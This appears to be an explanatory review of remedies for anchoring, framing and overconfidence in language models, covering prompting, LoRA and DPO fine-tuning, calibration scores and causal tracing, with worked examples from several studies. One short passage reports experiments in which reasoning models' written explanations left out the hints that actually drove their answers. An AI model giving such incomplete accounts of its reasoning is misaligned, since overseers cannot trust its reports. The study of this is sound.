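# Prompts versus fine-tuning as remedies for anchoring, framing and overconfidence in language models

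## The errors, the remedies and what counts as a lasting fix

Anchoring, framing and overconfidence are errors of judgment that psychologists first described in people and researchers have since found in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, and repeating. Those probabilities depend on the text so far, including the user's prompt, and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Correcting an error of judgment therefore means changing the text, the weights or both. Researchers have tried both approaches, but a correction that works on the questions its makers had in mind may still fail on others.

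### Three errors, in people and in models

An anchoring effect is a shift in an estimate toward a number that should not matter. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which subjects watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

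The experiment can be run on a language model almost unchanged. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models whether Norway has more or fewer than 2500 fjords, and then how many it has. Another prompt mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114, then asks what a pelican weighs. The slot machine is the cleaner test, because someone who asks "higher or lower than 2500?" might be giving a hint, and using a hint isn't obviously wrong. For questions with a high and a low anchor, Huang and colleagues used an index from psychology, which divides the gap between the two median estimates by the gap between the two anchors. A value of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The wheel of fortune experiment gives 20/55, or about 0.36.

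A framing effect is a change of choice when the same facts are put in different words. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), 152 people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% chose the certain option. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives models a simpler test with one action and one probability. For example, the prompt describes a treatment as having either a 60% chance of a favourable outcome or a 40% chance of not achieving it, and the model must give a recommendation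 of yes, no or uncertain.

Overconfidence means stating more confidence than one's accuracy warrants. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article reviewed studies in which people gave a range for an unknown quantity, such as the Dow-Jones average or the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, wide enough that they were 98% sure it contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges 2% of the time, but it did so about 30% of the time, for experts as well as novices. To test a model, a prompt can ask a factual question and the probability that the model's answer is right. A model that says 90% on many such questions and gets 60% of them right is overconfident.

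The widest count of such errors comes from Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*. They built 220 decision scenarios with psychologists, put variations of them to 45 models, and collected over 2.8 million answers. The scenarios covered eight biases, including anchoring and framing but not overconfidence. The average share of biased answers across the eight ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. The range for framing alone was much wider, from about 6% to 87%.

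These percentages are rough. One sample question mentions that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and asks how many people live in Florida; an answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased. But a model that lacks accurate information about Florida's population might give that answer even without the interstate figure, and a model that guesses will sometimes pick the biased option. The 45 models are also no longer current, but the errors persist in newer ones. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that switching from gain to loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases.

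### The remedies, from the prompt to the weights

The simplest remedy is an instruction, which the user can write into the question or whoever deploys the model can put in a system instruction, standing text that precedes every conversation. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, used the sentence "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias", order bias being a preference for an option because of its place in a list. Instructions can also make a bias worse. In another test, Sumita and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to answer as most people would. They told it that a majority preferred one of two texts, and later that the majority preferred the other. The model sided with the supposed majority both times in 52.4% of pairs without the instruction and 95.5% with it.

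Chain-of-thought prompting means asking the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text that shapes the next one, so the final answer depends on the intermediate steps as well as the question. Reasoning models do this unprompted because their developers trained them to. The hope is that a model that first lists what it knows about pelicans will rely less on the slot machine's number.

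Rewriting the question goes further, because it changes the misleading text itself. Zhang and colleagues restated each probability as a pair, so the model reads both the 60% chance of success and the 40% chance of failure, whichever one the user supplied. But a person or program first has to identify which part of the question is misleading, which is easy with complementary percentages and much harder with a number that may or may not be relevant.

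Instructions, requests for reasoning and rewritten questions are in-context remedies. They don't change the model's weights, and they work only while their text is in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, which changes its weights and so affects how it responds to every later prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts paired with target answers. The training procedure nudges the weights so that each target becomes more probable given its prompt. To treat anchoring, the pairs might join prompts that contain an irrelevant number to the answers that the model gives without it. Adjusting billions of weights is expensive, so many experimenters use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

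$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, the two together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. However, $BA$ can only express a limited kind of change to $W$.

Preference fine-tuning replaces the single target with a comparison between a better and a worse answer. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model without drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. The RLHF problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the starting model's probability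 for each answer by an exponential function of its reward and then rescales. Solving that equation for the reward expresses it through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, and what remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

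Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The term $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The first fraction measures how much more likely training has made the preferred answer, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to its starting point. With a small $\beta$, the probabilities must move a long way before the loss falls much. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, the implied probability that the preferred answer is chosen over the rejected one. The negative logarithm turns that number into a penalty, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over the training pairs.

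At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. The formula favors the preferred answer whether or not it is true, so the trained model can be no less biased than the preferences. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, name biased human raters as one cause of cognitive biases in models, alongside pretraining text and network design.

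In reinforcement learning more broadly, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Training usually still includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward need not come from people, which is an advantage for treating overconfidence because a short formula can score a stated probability against the outcome. With SFT, the experimenter has to decide beforehand what confidence the model should state.

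### Scoring confidence

Choosing the right formula requires a definition of good confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, so about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

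Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It stated 90% confidence on five of them and 60% on the other five, and got three right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.15. The table compares this case with three others in which the model also gets six of ten right but states different confidence levels.

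| Stated confidence | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (3 right), 60% on five (3 right) | 75% | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| 60% on all ten (6 right) | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five (4 right), 40% on five (2 right) | 60% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 30% on all ten (6 right) | 30% | 0.30 | 0.33 |

A model that says 60% every time has a perfect ECE and gives its user no help in telling good answers from bad ones. The model in the third row is equally well calibrated and far more useful. ECE cannot separate the two. The Brier score can. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The last row is an overcorrection, where a remedy for overconfidence has pushed the model into the opposite error. ECE registers the damage but has no sign, so one needs the average confidence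 as well to see which way the model is wrong. (Ten answers are enough for arithmetic and far too few for a verdict. Three right out of five could easily be luck.)

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability that he or she actually holds. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is

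$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, charges the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A rule that looks just as sensible, charging the plain distance between $p$ and the outcome, is not proper. With $q = 0.6$ its expected penalty is 0.48 for an honest 60% and only 0.40 for a claim of certainty. Training on it would teach exaggeration.

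Tversky and Kahneman noted that offering people proper scoring rules as incentives did not eliminate overconfidence. An experimenter can do something similar with a language model by describing the rule in the prompt, but can also use the rule as the training reward, so that it acts directly on the model's weights.

### What a bias score needs for comparison

Anchoring and framing raise a different measurement problem because a single answer seldom reveals them, as the Florida question showed. The usual solution is a paired control. In *CogBias* (2026), for example, every test item has two matched versions, one with the trigger (an irrelevant anchor, a vivid anecdote) and one without. The difference between the answers is the evidence of bias.

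Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, turned this difference into a signed score, using paired items from a set of 30,000 tests that Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, had built. The model picks an option on a scale with $n$ steps, ten times for each version, and the score is

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

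where $\mu_T$ is the average choice with the trigger, $\mu_C$ the average choice without it, and $k$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so that positive scores always point the way human bias does. If the average on an 11-point scale goes from 5 to 7 in the human direction, $s$ is 0.2. A negative score means that the trigger pushed the model the other way. Averages of $s$ need care, because items at $+0.3$ and $-0.3$ cancel to zero although the trigger moved both answers. Kraishan therefore also reports the size of the score without its sign.

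The control should differ from the trigger version as little as possible. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) kept the slot-machine sentence and replaced only the number with a string of X's of the same token length. Deleting the sentence would also have changed the prompt's length and topic.

Even with a well-matched pair of prompts, the answers may differ by chance, because most models sample their tokens and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Zhang and colleagues measured this by sending each prompt to three models three times. Repeats of the same frame disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, and answers to opposite frames disagreed in 34.32%. The second figure is evidence of a framing effect because it is much higher than the first.

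Repeating a test controls for chance but not for a model's general sensitivity to wording, which can be large. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the answer flipped in 14.9% of them. Rewording one sentence in each question without changing its meaning flipped 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result is not good evidence of gender bias on its own. When they applied the same comparison to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests for the influence of gender and style remained significant. The method did still detect a gender bias in how models guess occupations from biographies.

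The framing result of Zhang and colleagues needs some further support by this stricter standard, because switching from a gain frame to a loss frame is itself a rewording. The consistent direction of the effect provides that support, since the loss frame raised the average risk rating in all seven models, while harmless rewording should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them.

### Tests of a lasting fix

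A remedy that brings a bias score down to its baseline has worked on the test items, but Song and colleagues warn that biases corrected in one context often return when the context changes. Such a change is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to build or train the remedy and the cases it is later applied to. A remedy that works under a small shift can still fail under a larger one.

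The easiest test of whether a remedy generalises uses new items of the same kind, with different questions and anchors in the same format. Fine-tuning needs at least this test because a model can memorise its training answers. Prompts need it too, because people tune their wording on examples. Zhang and colleagues set aside eight scenarios for checks during development and tested their remedies on 32 others.

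A change of wording or format is a harder test for a remedy. A model that has learned to resist anchors in multiple-choice questions may not resist them when it must produce a number. With people, format alone can reverse the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to give values that the true quantity had a 10% chance of falling beyond. It fell beyond them 24% of the time, so the group was overconfident. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds of the true quantity falling beyond them. Events to which this group gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, so its judgments were too cautious. A remedy tuned on one format could easily make answers in the other worse.

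The next test is a new domain, such as medical questions for a model whose training examples were all about finance. The test furthest from the training examples uses a held-out bias, one that never appeared in them. If training against anchoring also reduced framing effects, the model would have learned something broader than distrust of irrelevant numbers. A remedy that fails this last test can still be useful, as long as nobody presents it as a general cure.

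At every step, the model must still respond to relevant information. A model that answers "uncertain" to everything shows no framing effect, but it also ignores information that should change its answer. A corrected model's advice should still change when the chance of success actually falls from 80% to 20%, and training it to ignore irrelevant numbers should not make it ignore relevant ones.

### Signs of a hidden error

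A remedy can also pass these tests without removing the bias, because a bias can shift the probabilities of a model's answers without changing its final answer. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85. The model still answers yes, so the shift doesn't appear in a count of changed answers, but the same shift could change the answer to a question where "yes" and "no" are closer in probability. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) therefore measures anchoring through the probabilities of the candidate answers.

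Owusu and colleagues did so with nine fixed options per question, including the correct value and both anchors. They averaged the options, weighted by the model's probabilities, and compared the result with the average under the X-string control. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, a high anchor raised this average by about a fifth of the range of the options, and a low anchor lowered it by about a seventh. The shifts were larger than in the same model before instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Without that access, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Huang and colleagues did with 100 samples per condition.

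Overshooting is another sign. If a warning about anchors makes a model give lower estimates after a high anchor than after none, the anchor is still affecting the answer, but in the opposite direction. A measure that counts only movement toward the anchor would score this as a complete success. Kraishan's signed score detects the reversal, much as comparing average confidence with accuracy reveals underconfidence in a model that now gives 30% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time.

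A model's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its answer. Kraishan summarises two earlier experiments. In one, models' explanations never mentioned the cue that had produced their answers. In the other, reasoning models in most cases did not mention the hints that had influenced their answers. So a chain-of-thought that doesn't mention the anchor is weak evidence that the anchor had no influence, and one that dismisses the anchor as irrelevant is not conclusive either. The anchor's influence can be checked by rerunning the prompt without it and seeing whether the answer changes.

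## Anchoring: prompts, fine-tuning and decoding changes on one set of questions

Huang and colleagues tried six remedies for anchoring on the same 100 SynAnchors questions. Three add text to the prompt, one fine-tunes the model, one changes how the model picks its tokens, and one makes the model write brief reasoning before its final answer. Most of them did little, and some made anchoring worse. The reasoning remedy cut the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% in one model but left it almost unchanged in another. The fine-tuning barely helped either model, probably because of what its training examples contained.

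### Two procedures and two measures

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted the questions from a few human-written examples. Human annotators then filtered the questions and looked up the true values. They preferred obscure facts, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter, because a model that has already learned the answer relies little on an anchor.

Sixty of the questions use the two-step procedure of the Norway question, a higher-or-lower comparison followed by an estimate, which psychologists call semantic priming. One of them asks how many billion cubic metres of water the world's avocado growers use each year. The true value is 6.9, the low anchor is 3.65 and the high anchor is 10.85. Huang and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 15% of the answers to each version and computed the Anchor Index, the same ratio that gave 0.36 for the wheel of fortune:

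$$\text{A-Index} = \left|\frac{\text{Median}_{\text{high}} - \text{Median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{Anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{Anchor}_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

Suppose the anchors are 7.2 apart and the median estimate is 5.0 after the low anchor and 8.6 after the high one. The index is then 3.6/7.2, or 0.5. Experiments with people usually give values between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues count a question as anchored if its index is above 0.4 and the two groups of answers differ significantly in a t-test.

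The other 40 questions use numerical priming, the one-step procedure of the slot-machine prompt. One prompt gives the number of socks in a drawer as 939 and then asks how many billion trees grow in the Amazon rainforest. The model answers 100 times with the socks and 100 times without them, and the measure is the average relative error across the pairs:

$$\text{R-Error} = \text{Mean}\left(\left|\frac{v_{\text{anchor}} - v_{\text{orig}}}{v_{\text{orig}}}\right|\right)$$

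If three pairs of answers go from 400 to 500, from 400 to 400 and from 390 to 585, the relative changes are 0.25, 0 and 0.5, and the average is 0.25. The question counts as anchored if this average is above 0.2 and a t-test on the pairs is significant.

Relative error is a crude measure of anchoring. It ignores direction, so a model whose answer drops from 400 to 300 after reading about 939 socks scores the same as one whose answer rises to 500. It also picks up random variation. A model that answered 300 half the time and 500 the other half, with or without the socks, would have an average relative error of about 0.27. The t-test would usually keep that case from counting as anchoring, but when answers vary this much it is the only effective check, and a small systematic shift could pass it. The comparison prompt also omits the whole sentence about socks, a flaw that Owusu and colleagues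 avoid by using X-strings.

The two-step questions have a better measure, although a model might reasonably take their anchors as hints. Their index also drops the sign, so it would record ordinary anchoring if a remedy overcorrected and the model gave lower estimates after the high anchor than after the low one.

### Six remedies on two models

Huang and colleagues first tested 11 models without any remedy. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22.0% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode to 60.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then tried the remedies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two small open models from 2024.

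The simplest prompt is an instruction to interpret the question carefully and think cautiously. Another supplies background knowledge that doesn't reveal the answer. For a question about how many pieces of plastic packaging British homes throw away, the background is that the country has about 27.8 million households. Another remedy is to show the model its previous answer and ask it to rethink and give a more accurate one.

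The decoding remedy, DoLa, changes how the model chooses each token from its calculations. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and an intermediate layer can already provide a rough prediction of the next token. DoLa compares an earlier prediction with the final one and favors tokens whose probability rose between the two. If an anchor mostly affects the early layers, this comparison might cancel some of its influence. Huang and colleagues tried one version that compares the final layer with lower layers and one that compares it with higher layers.

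They designed the last remedy, Anti-DP (short for anti-dual-process), themselves. Dual-process theory in psychology distinguishes fast, automatic judgment from slow, deliberate correction, and attributes anchoring to too little correction. After the usual conversation, the Anti-DP prompt tells the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value, and to ask itself, "How would I assess this if no reference value is provided?" The model writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning, and a final prompt asks for a more accurate answer based on that reasoning.

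The table gives the percentage of questions that count as anchored under each remedy.

| Remedy | Llama, two-step | Llama, one-step | Llama, all | Qwen, two-step | Qwen, one-step | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| "Think carefully" prompt | 38.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Background knowledge | 43.3 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
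| Second try | 36.7 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 38.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 36.7 | 38.9 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| DoLa, higher layers | 38.3 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Anti-DP | 19.0 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 |

Many of these differences are tiny. Calculated from the percentages, Llama's baseline is about 34 anchored questions out of 98 usable ones, and its "think carefully" result is about 35 out of 95, an increase of one anchored question. Fine-tuning reduced the number of anchored questions by about two for Llama and three for Qwen.

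The "think carefully" prompt had little chance of working because the system instruction in these tests calls for concise answers and avoiding full sentences. A model that follows it cannot write out its reasoning. The request for a second try has the same limitation, and it also keeps the model's first answer in the text, where it may act as another anchor. In Qwen, the second-try request raised the two-step share from 43.3% to 55.0%.

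Background knowledge had the largest effect, but in the wrong direction, more than doubling Llama's one-step share from 29.0% to 62.2%. One possible reason is that the background often contains a number of its own, such as the 27.8 million households, and a second number may make answers less steady if the model already has trouble using one. But it slightly lowered Qwen's two-step share, so it's hard to draw a general rule.

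On the two-step questions, Anti-DP cut the count from 23 of 60 to about 11 of 58 in Llama, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance, and from 26 of 60 to about 20 of 58 in Qwen. It failed on the one-step questions, where Qwen's share rose from 35.0% to 50.0%. That rise cancelled Qwen's two-step gain and left its total at 40.8%. Llama's one-step share also rose, from 29.0% to 33.3%, although its average relative error fell slightly. Huang and colleagues nevertheless treat Qwen's result as the only exception to Anti-DP's success.

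The wording of the prompt may explain the split. A higher-or-lower question contains a reference value for the model to set aside, but the number of socks in a drawer isn't presented as one. Telling a model to be careful with reference values could make it treat the number of socks as a possible reference value. The extra reasoning may also have made the answers more variable, which would raise the relative error without any additional anchoring. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

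The comparison also cannot show that reasoning is what helped on the two-step questions, because Anti-DP combines a warning about reference values, a suggestion to imagine the question without one, another turn of conversation and room to write. A fair comparison would give the model the same 128 tokens with a neutral request to think step by step. Huang and colleagues do offer one piece of indirect evidence for reasoning. The text that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the model resisted it. They infer that other information gradually dilutes the anchor, but the correlation could also arise because some questions are easier and give the model less reason to mention the anchor.

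### What the fine-tuning examples could teach

Huang and colleagues call their fine-tuning "adversarial", which usually implies training on inputs designed to make a model fail. According to their appendix, though, they trained the model on the "unbiased questions of the dataset" and its own "unbiased conversations". They print no example, but these were probably plain questions without an anchor, together with the model's answers.

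Such training never shows the model an anchor, so it can't show the model ignoring one. A simple formula makes the problem clearer. Suppose that a model's estimate without an anchor is $m$, and that an anchor $a$ pulls the estimate a fraction $s$ of the way toward itself:

$$\text{estimate} = m + s\,(a - m) = (1-s)\,m + s\,a$$

The estimates after a high and a low anchor then differ by $s$ times the distance between the anchors, so the Anchor Index equals $s$, whatever $m$ is. Fine-tuning on anchor-free questions can change $m$, but $s$ has no effect on the training loss. For the avocado question with $s = 0.5$, if the model's own estimate is 5.0, it answers 4.325 after the low anchor and 7.925 after the high one. If training corrects its estimate to 6.9, the answers become 5.275 and 8.875. Their average is closer to the truth, but they are still 3.6 apart.

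In a real network, training that changes what a model knows may also change how strongly it responds to anchors, but nothing in the training pushes that response toward zero. The two-step results fit this account. Llama's average index was 0.394 before and after the fine-tuning, and Qwen's went from 0.463 to 0.464.

The phrase "unbiased conversations" could also mean conversations that contained an anchor the model resisted. Training on these would be only a little better, because the model already gives the target answers and there would be almost nothing to correct. It would be more useful to pair prompts whose anchors shift the model's answer with the answers it gives without an anchor. Later experiments with other biases trained models on pairs of this kind.

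Huang and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models in a way that further dilutes any effect. They divided the questions into a training set and a test set, then combined the baseline results for the training questions with the fine-tuned models' results for the test questions. If half the questions were in the training set, a drop of ten percentage points on the test questions would appear in the total as a drop of five. A shortage of trainable weights is a less likely explanation, because their LoRA matrices had 64 columns in $B$ and 64 rows in $A$, eight times as many as in the earlier example.

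So the weak result doesn't count for much against fine-tuning in general. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a warning in the prompt only reduced a model's overreaction bias, a forecasting error, but training on rational forecasts left no statistically significant bias. In that experiment, the training targets were the answers the researchers wanted from the model.

### Where anchors act inside the network

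Huang and colleagues also looked for the place in the network where an anchor has its effect. They used causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model reads the whole prompt and the researchers record its internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to selected tokens, including the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower", which disturbs the model's answer. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean activation for one token at one layer. If the model's predictions return most of the way to those of the clean run, that activation carried information that mattered. The score is

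$$\Delta D_{KL} = D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{restored}}),$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A large positive score means that restoring the activation repaired much of the damage.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and generally no more than the words naming the question's subject. The model's own reply of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and that reasoning can therefore reduce it.

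Ten questions, six two-step and four one-step, are weak evidence for this. All ten were questions on which Llama had shown anchoring, so there is no comparison with questions on which it had not. The method also cannot easily distinguish a shallow influence from one that has moved to another token position. As a model processes a prompt, its attention mechanism copies information from earlier tokens to the position where the answer will appear. After that, restoring the activation at the anchor's own position changes little, even if the anchor's influence continues through every later layer. DoLa, which contrasts early with late layers, lowered the average index somewhat in both models but raised the relative error on the one-step questions. This is some evidence against the shallow account, or at least against an easy remedy based on it.

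Owusu and colleagues used a different method, which estimates how much each connection between a network's components contributes to the anchor's effect. They applied it to four models on 100 questions. The important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers in the two Llama models, but were mostly in the middle and later layers in the two Qwen models. So the early-layer result holds for Llama, the family in which Huang and colleagues found it, but not for Qwen, the other family on which they tested their remedies.

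Owusu and colleagues also found that high and low anchors act through much the same connections within a model, so repairing those connections directly might work for both. But further training can change which connections matter most. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of connections accounted for 92% of a low anchor's measured effect. When Owusu and colleagues used the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version instead, the figure fell to 29%. They suggest that developers may have to recheck a repair after each round of training.

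### Larger and newer models

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, preprint 2024, journal version 2026) had already given reasons to doubt that simple prompts remedy anchoring. It tested OpenAI's GPT models with facts and expert opinions as anchors. According to the summary in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models despite chain-of-thought and instructions to ignore the anchor. A shift toward an expert's opinion may be sensible, but once the model is told to ignore the opinion, any remaining shift is at least a failure to follow the instruction.

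AnchorBench (2026), a set of tests by Borjigin, Hermann, Cyron and Aydin, addresses this ambiguity by separating plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Jhang made a similar distinction using 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed the same number either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source. Jhang's index resembled that of Huang and colleagues but used logarithms to compare ratios, so an answer that is double the true value counts as much as an answer that is half of it.

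The random numbers hardly moved the average estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Part of this improvement comes from knowing the answers rather than resisting the anchors. The annotators of SynAnchors had picked facts that models were unlikely to know, but newer models know many of them. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the true values that Jhang dropped their anchoring results from the formal hypothesis tests.

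*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of exactly zero on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented quantities, which no model could know, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Telling it that the task was a test of anchoring didn't reduce the effect. The anchor may be the only number available for an invented quantity, so repeating it is more reasonable than it looks. Still, a low score on factual questions doesn't show that a model has learned to disregard anchors. Confidence may affect anchoring more than knowledge does. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which models resisted anchors when confident but wrong, and followed them when accurate but unsure.

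Jhang also tested a prompt remedy that has the model give five estimates with a weight for each, then uses their weighted average. The average index for random anchors fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b. These are descriptive averages, not confirmed effects, but like Anti-DP, the remedy helped in one setting and did harm in another. An instruction to restate the anchor before answering lowered anchoring on all five of Kraishan's test items, but it raised anchoring in one model.

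Newer models are also less able to rely on stored facts when the task is to judge something. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), eight models rated pieces of work, sometimes after reading information that included an earlier score. That information lowered the ratings from seven of the eight models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell the most, by about 0.7 points. Describing the work only as a revision generally lowered the ratings less. But the text with the score also differed from that description in other ways, so the score alone may not explain the rest of the drop.

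## Framing: instructing the model versus restating the question

Gain or loss wording is easier to remove from a question than an anchor is, because the question can give both the gain and the loss percentages. Zhang and colleagues found that restating the question this way worked far better than instructing the model to look past the wording. But restating removes the cue, so this result doesn't show that the model became less susceptible to it. Many slanted descriptions contain no percentage that could be restated both ways, and for those the evidence that any prompt helps is much weaker.

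### How the wording changed the advice

Zhang and colleagues built their test set, FrameBench-HPS, from 240 scenarios in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In each, a user is considering a serious step, such as starting a treatment or signing a settlement, and asks what to do. Each scenario is written with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome, and each of those versions has gain, loss and neutral wordings, which makes 2,880 prompts. The model makes a recommendation and rates the risk of the step from 1 to 5.

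The seven models averaged 32.4% but varied widely, with GPT-4o-mini at 63.3%, GPT-5 at 33.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8%. Only 42 (0.63%) of the 6,644 complete groups of gain, loss and neutral answers switched between yes and no. In 98.1% of the changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain", so a test that counted only yes/no switches would have found almost no framing effect.

In 1,301 groups, the model went from uncertain after the gain wording to no after the loss wording, and in another 681 it went from yes to uncertain. These two shifts toward no account for 92% of all the changes. A general sensitivity to wording would not produce such a lopsided result.

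Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation may be justified when a user's preferences are unknown. A user who mentions only the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a human adviser might reasonably take that into account. But the loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by 0.29 points on average. The user's worry doesn't justify that increase, because it doesn't make the investment riskier.

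GPT-5's result is surprising given the findings of *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which tested 20 models on choices between gambles. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording, while conversational models were not. The tasks may explain the difference. A 70% chance of $100 is worth $70 on average however it is worded, but the FrameBench-HPS prompts don't specify how much a good outcome is worth, so a model can't calculate a comparable average.

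### One question, two remedies

In one of the finance prompts, a user with $20,000 in savings is thinking of putting $8,000 into a friend's startup. At the 60% level, the gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Suppose a model answers "uncertain" to the first and "no" to the second, which is the most common kind of change between versions.

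Before trying any remedy, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts in a more conversational style to check that the framing effect didn't depend on their template. The startup user would still give the same sums and the same 60% or 40%. The advice changed about as often as with the original prompts.

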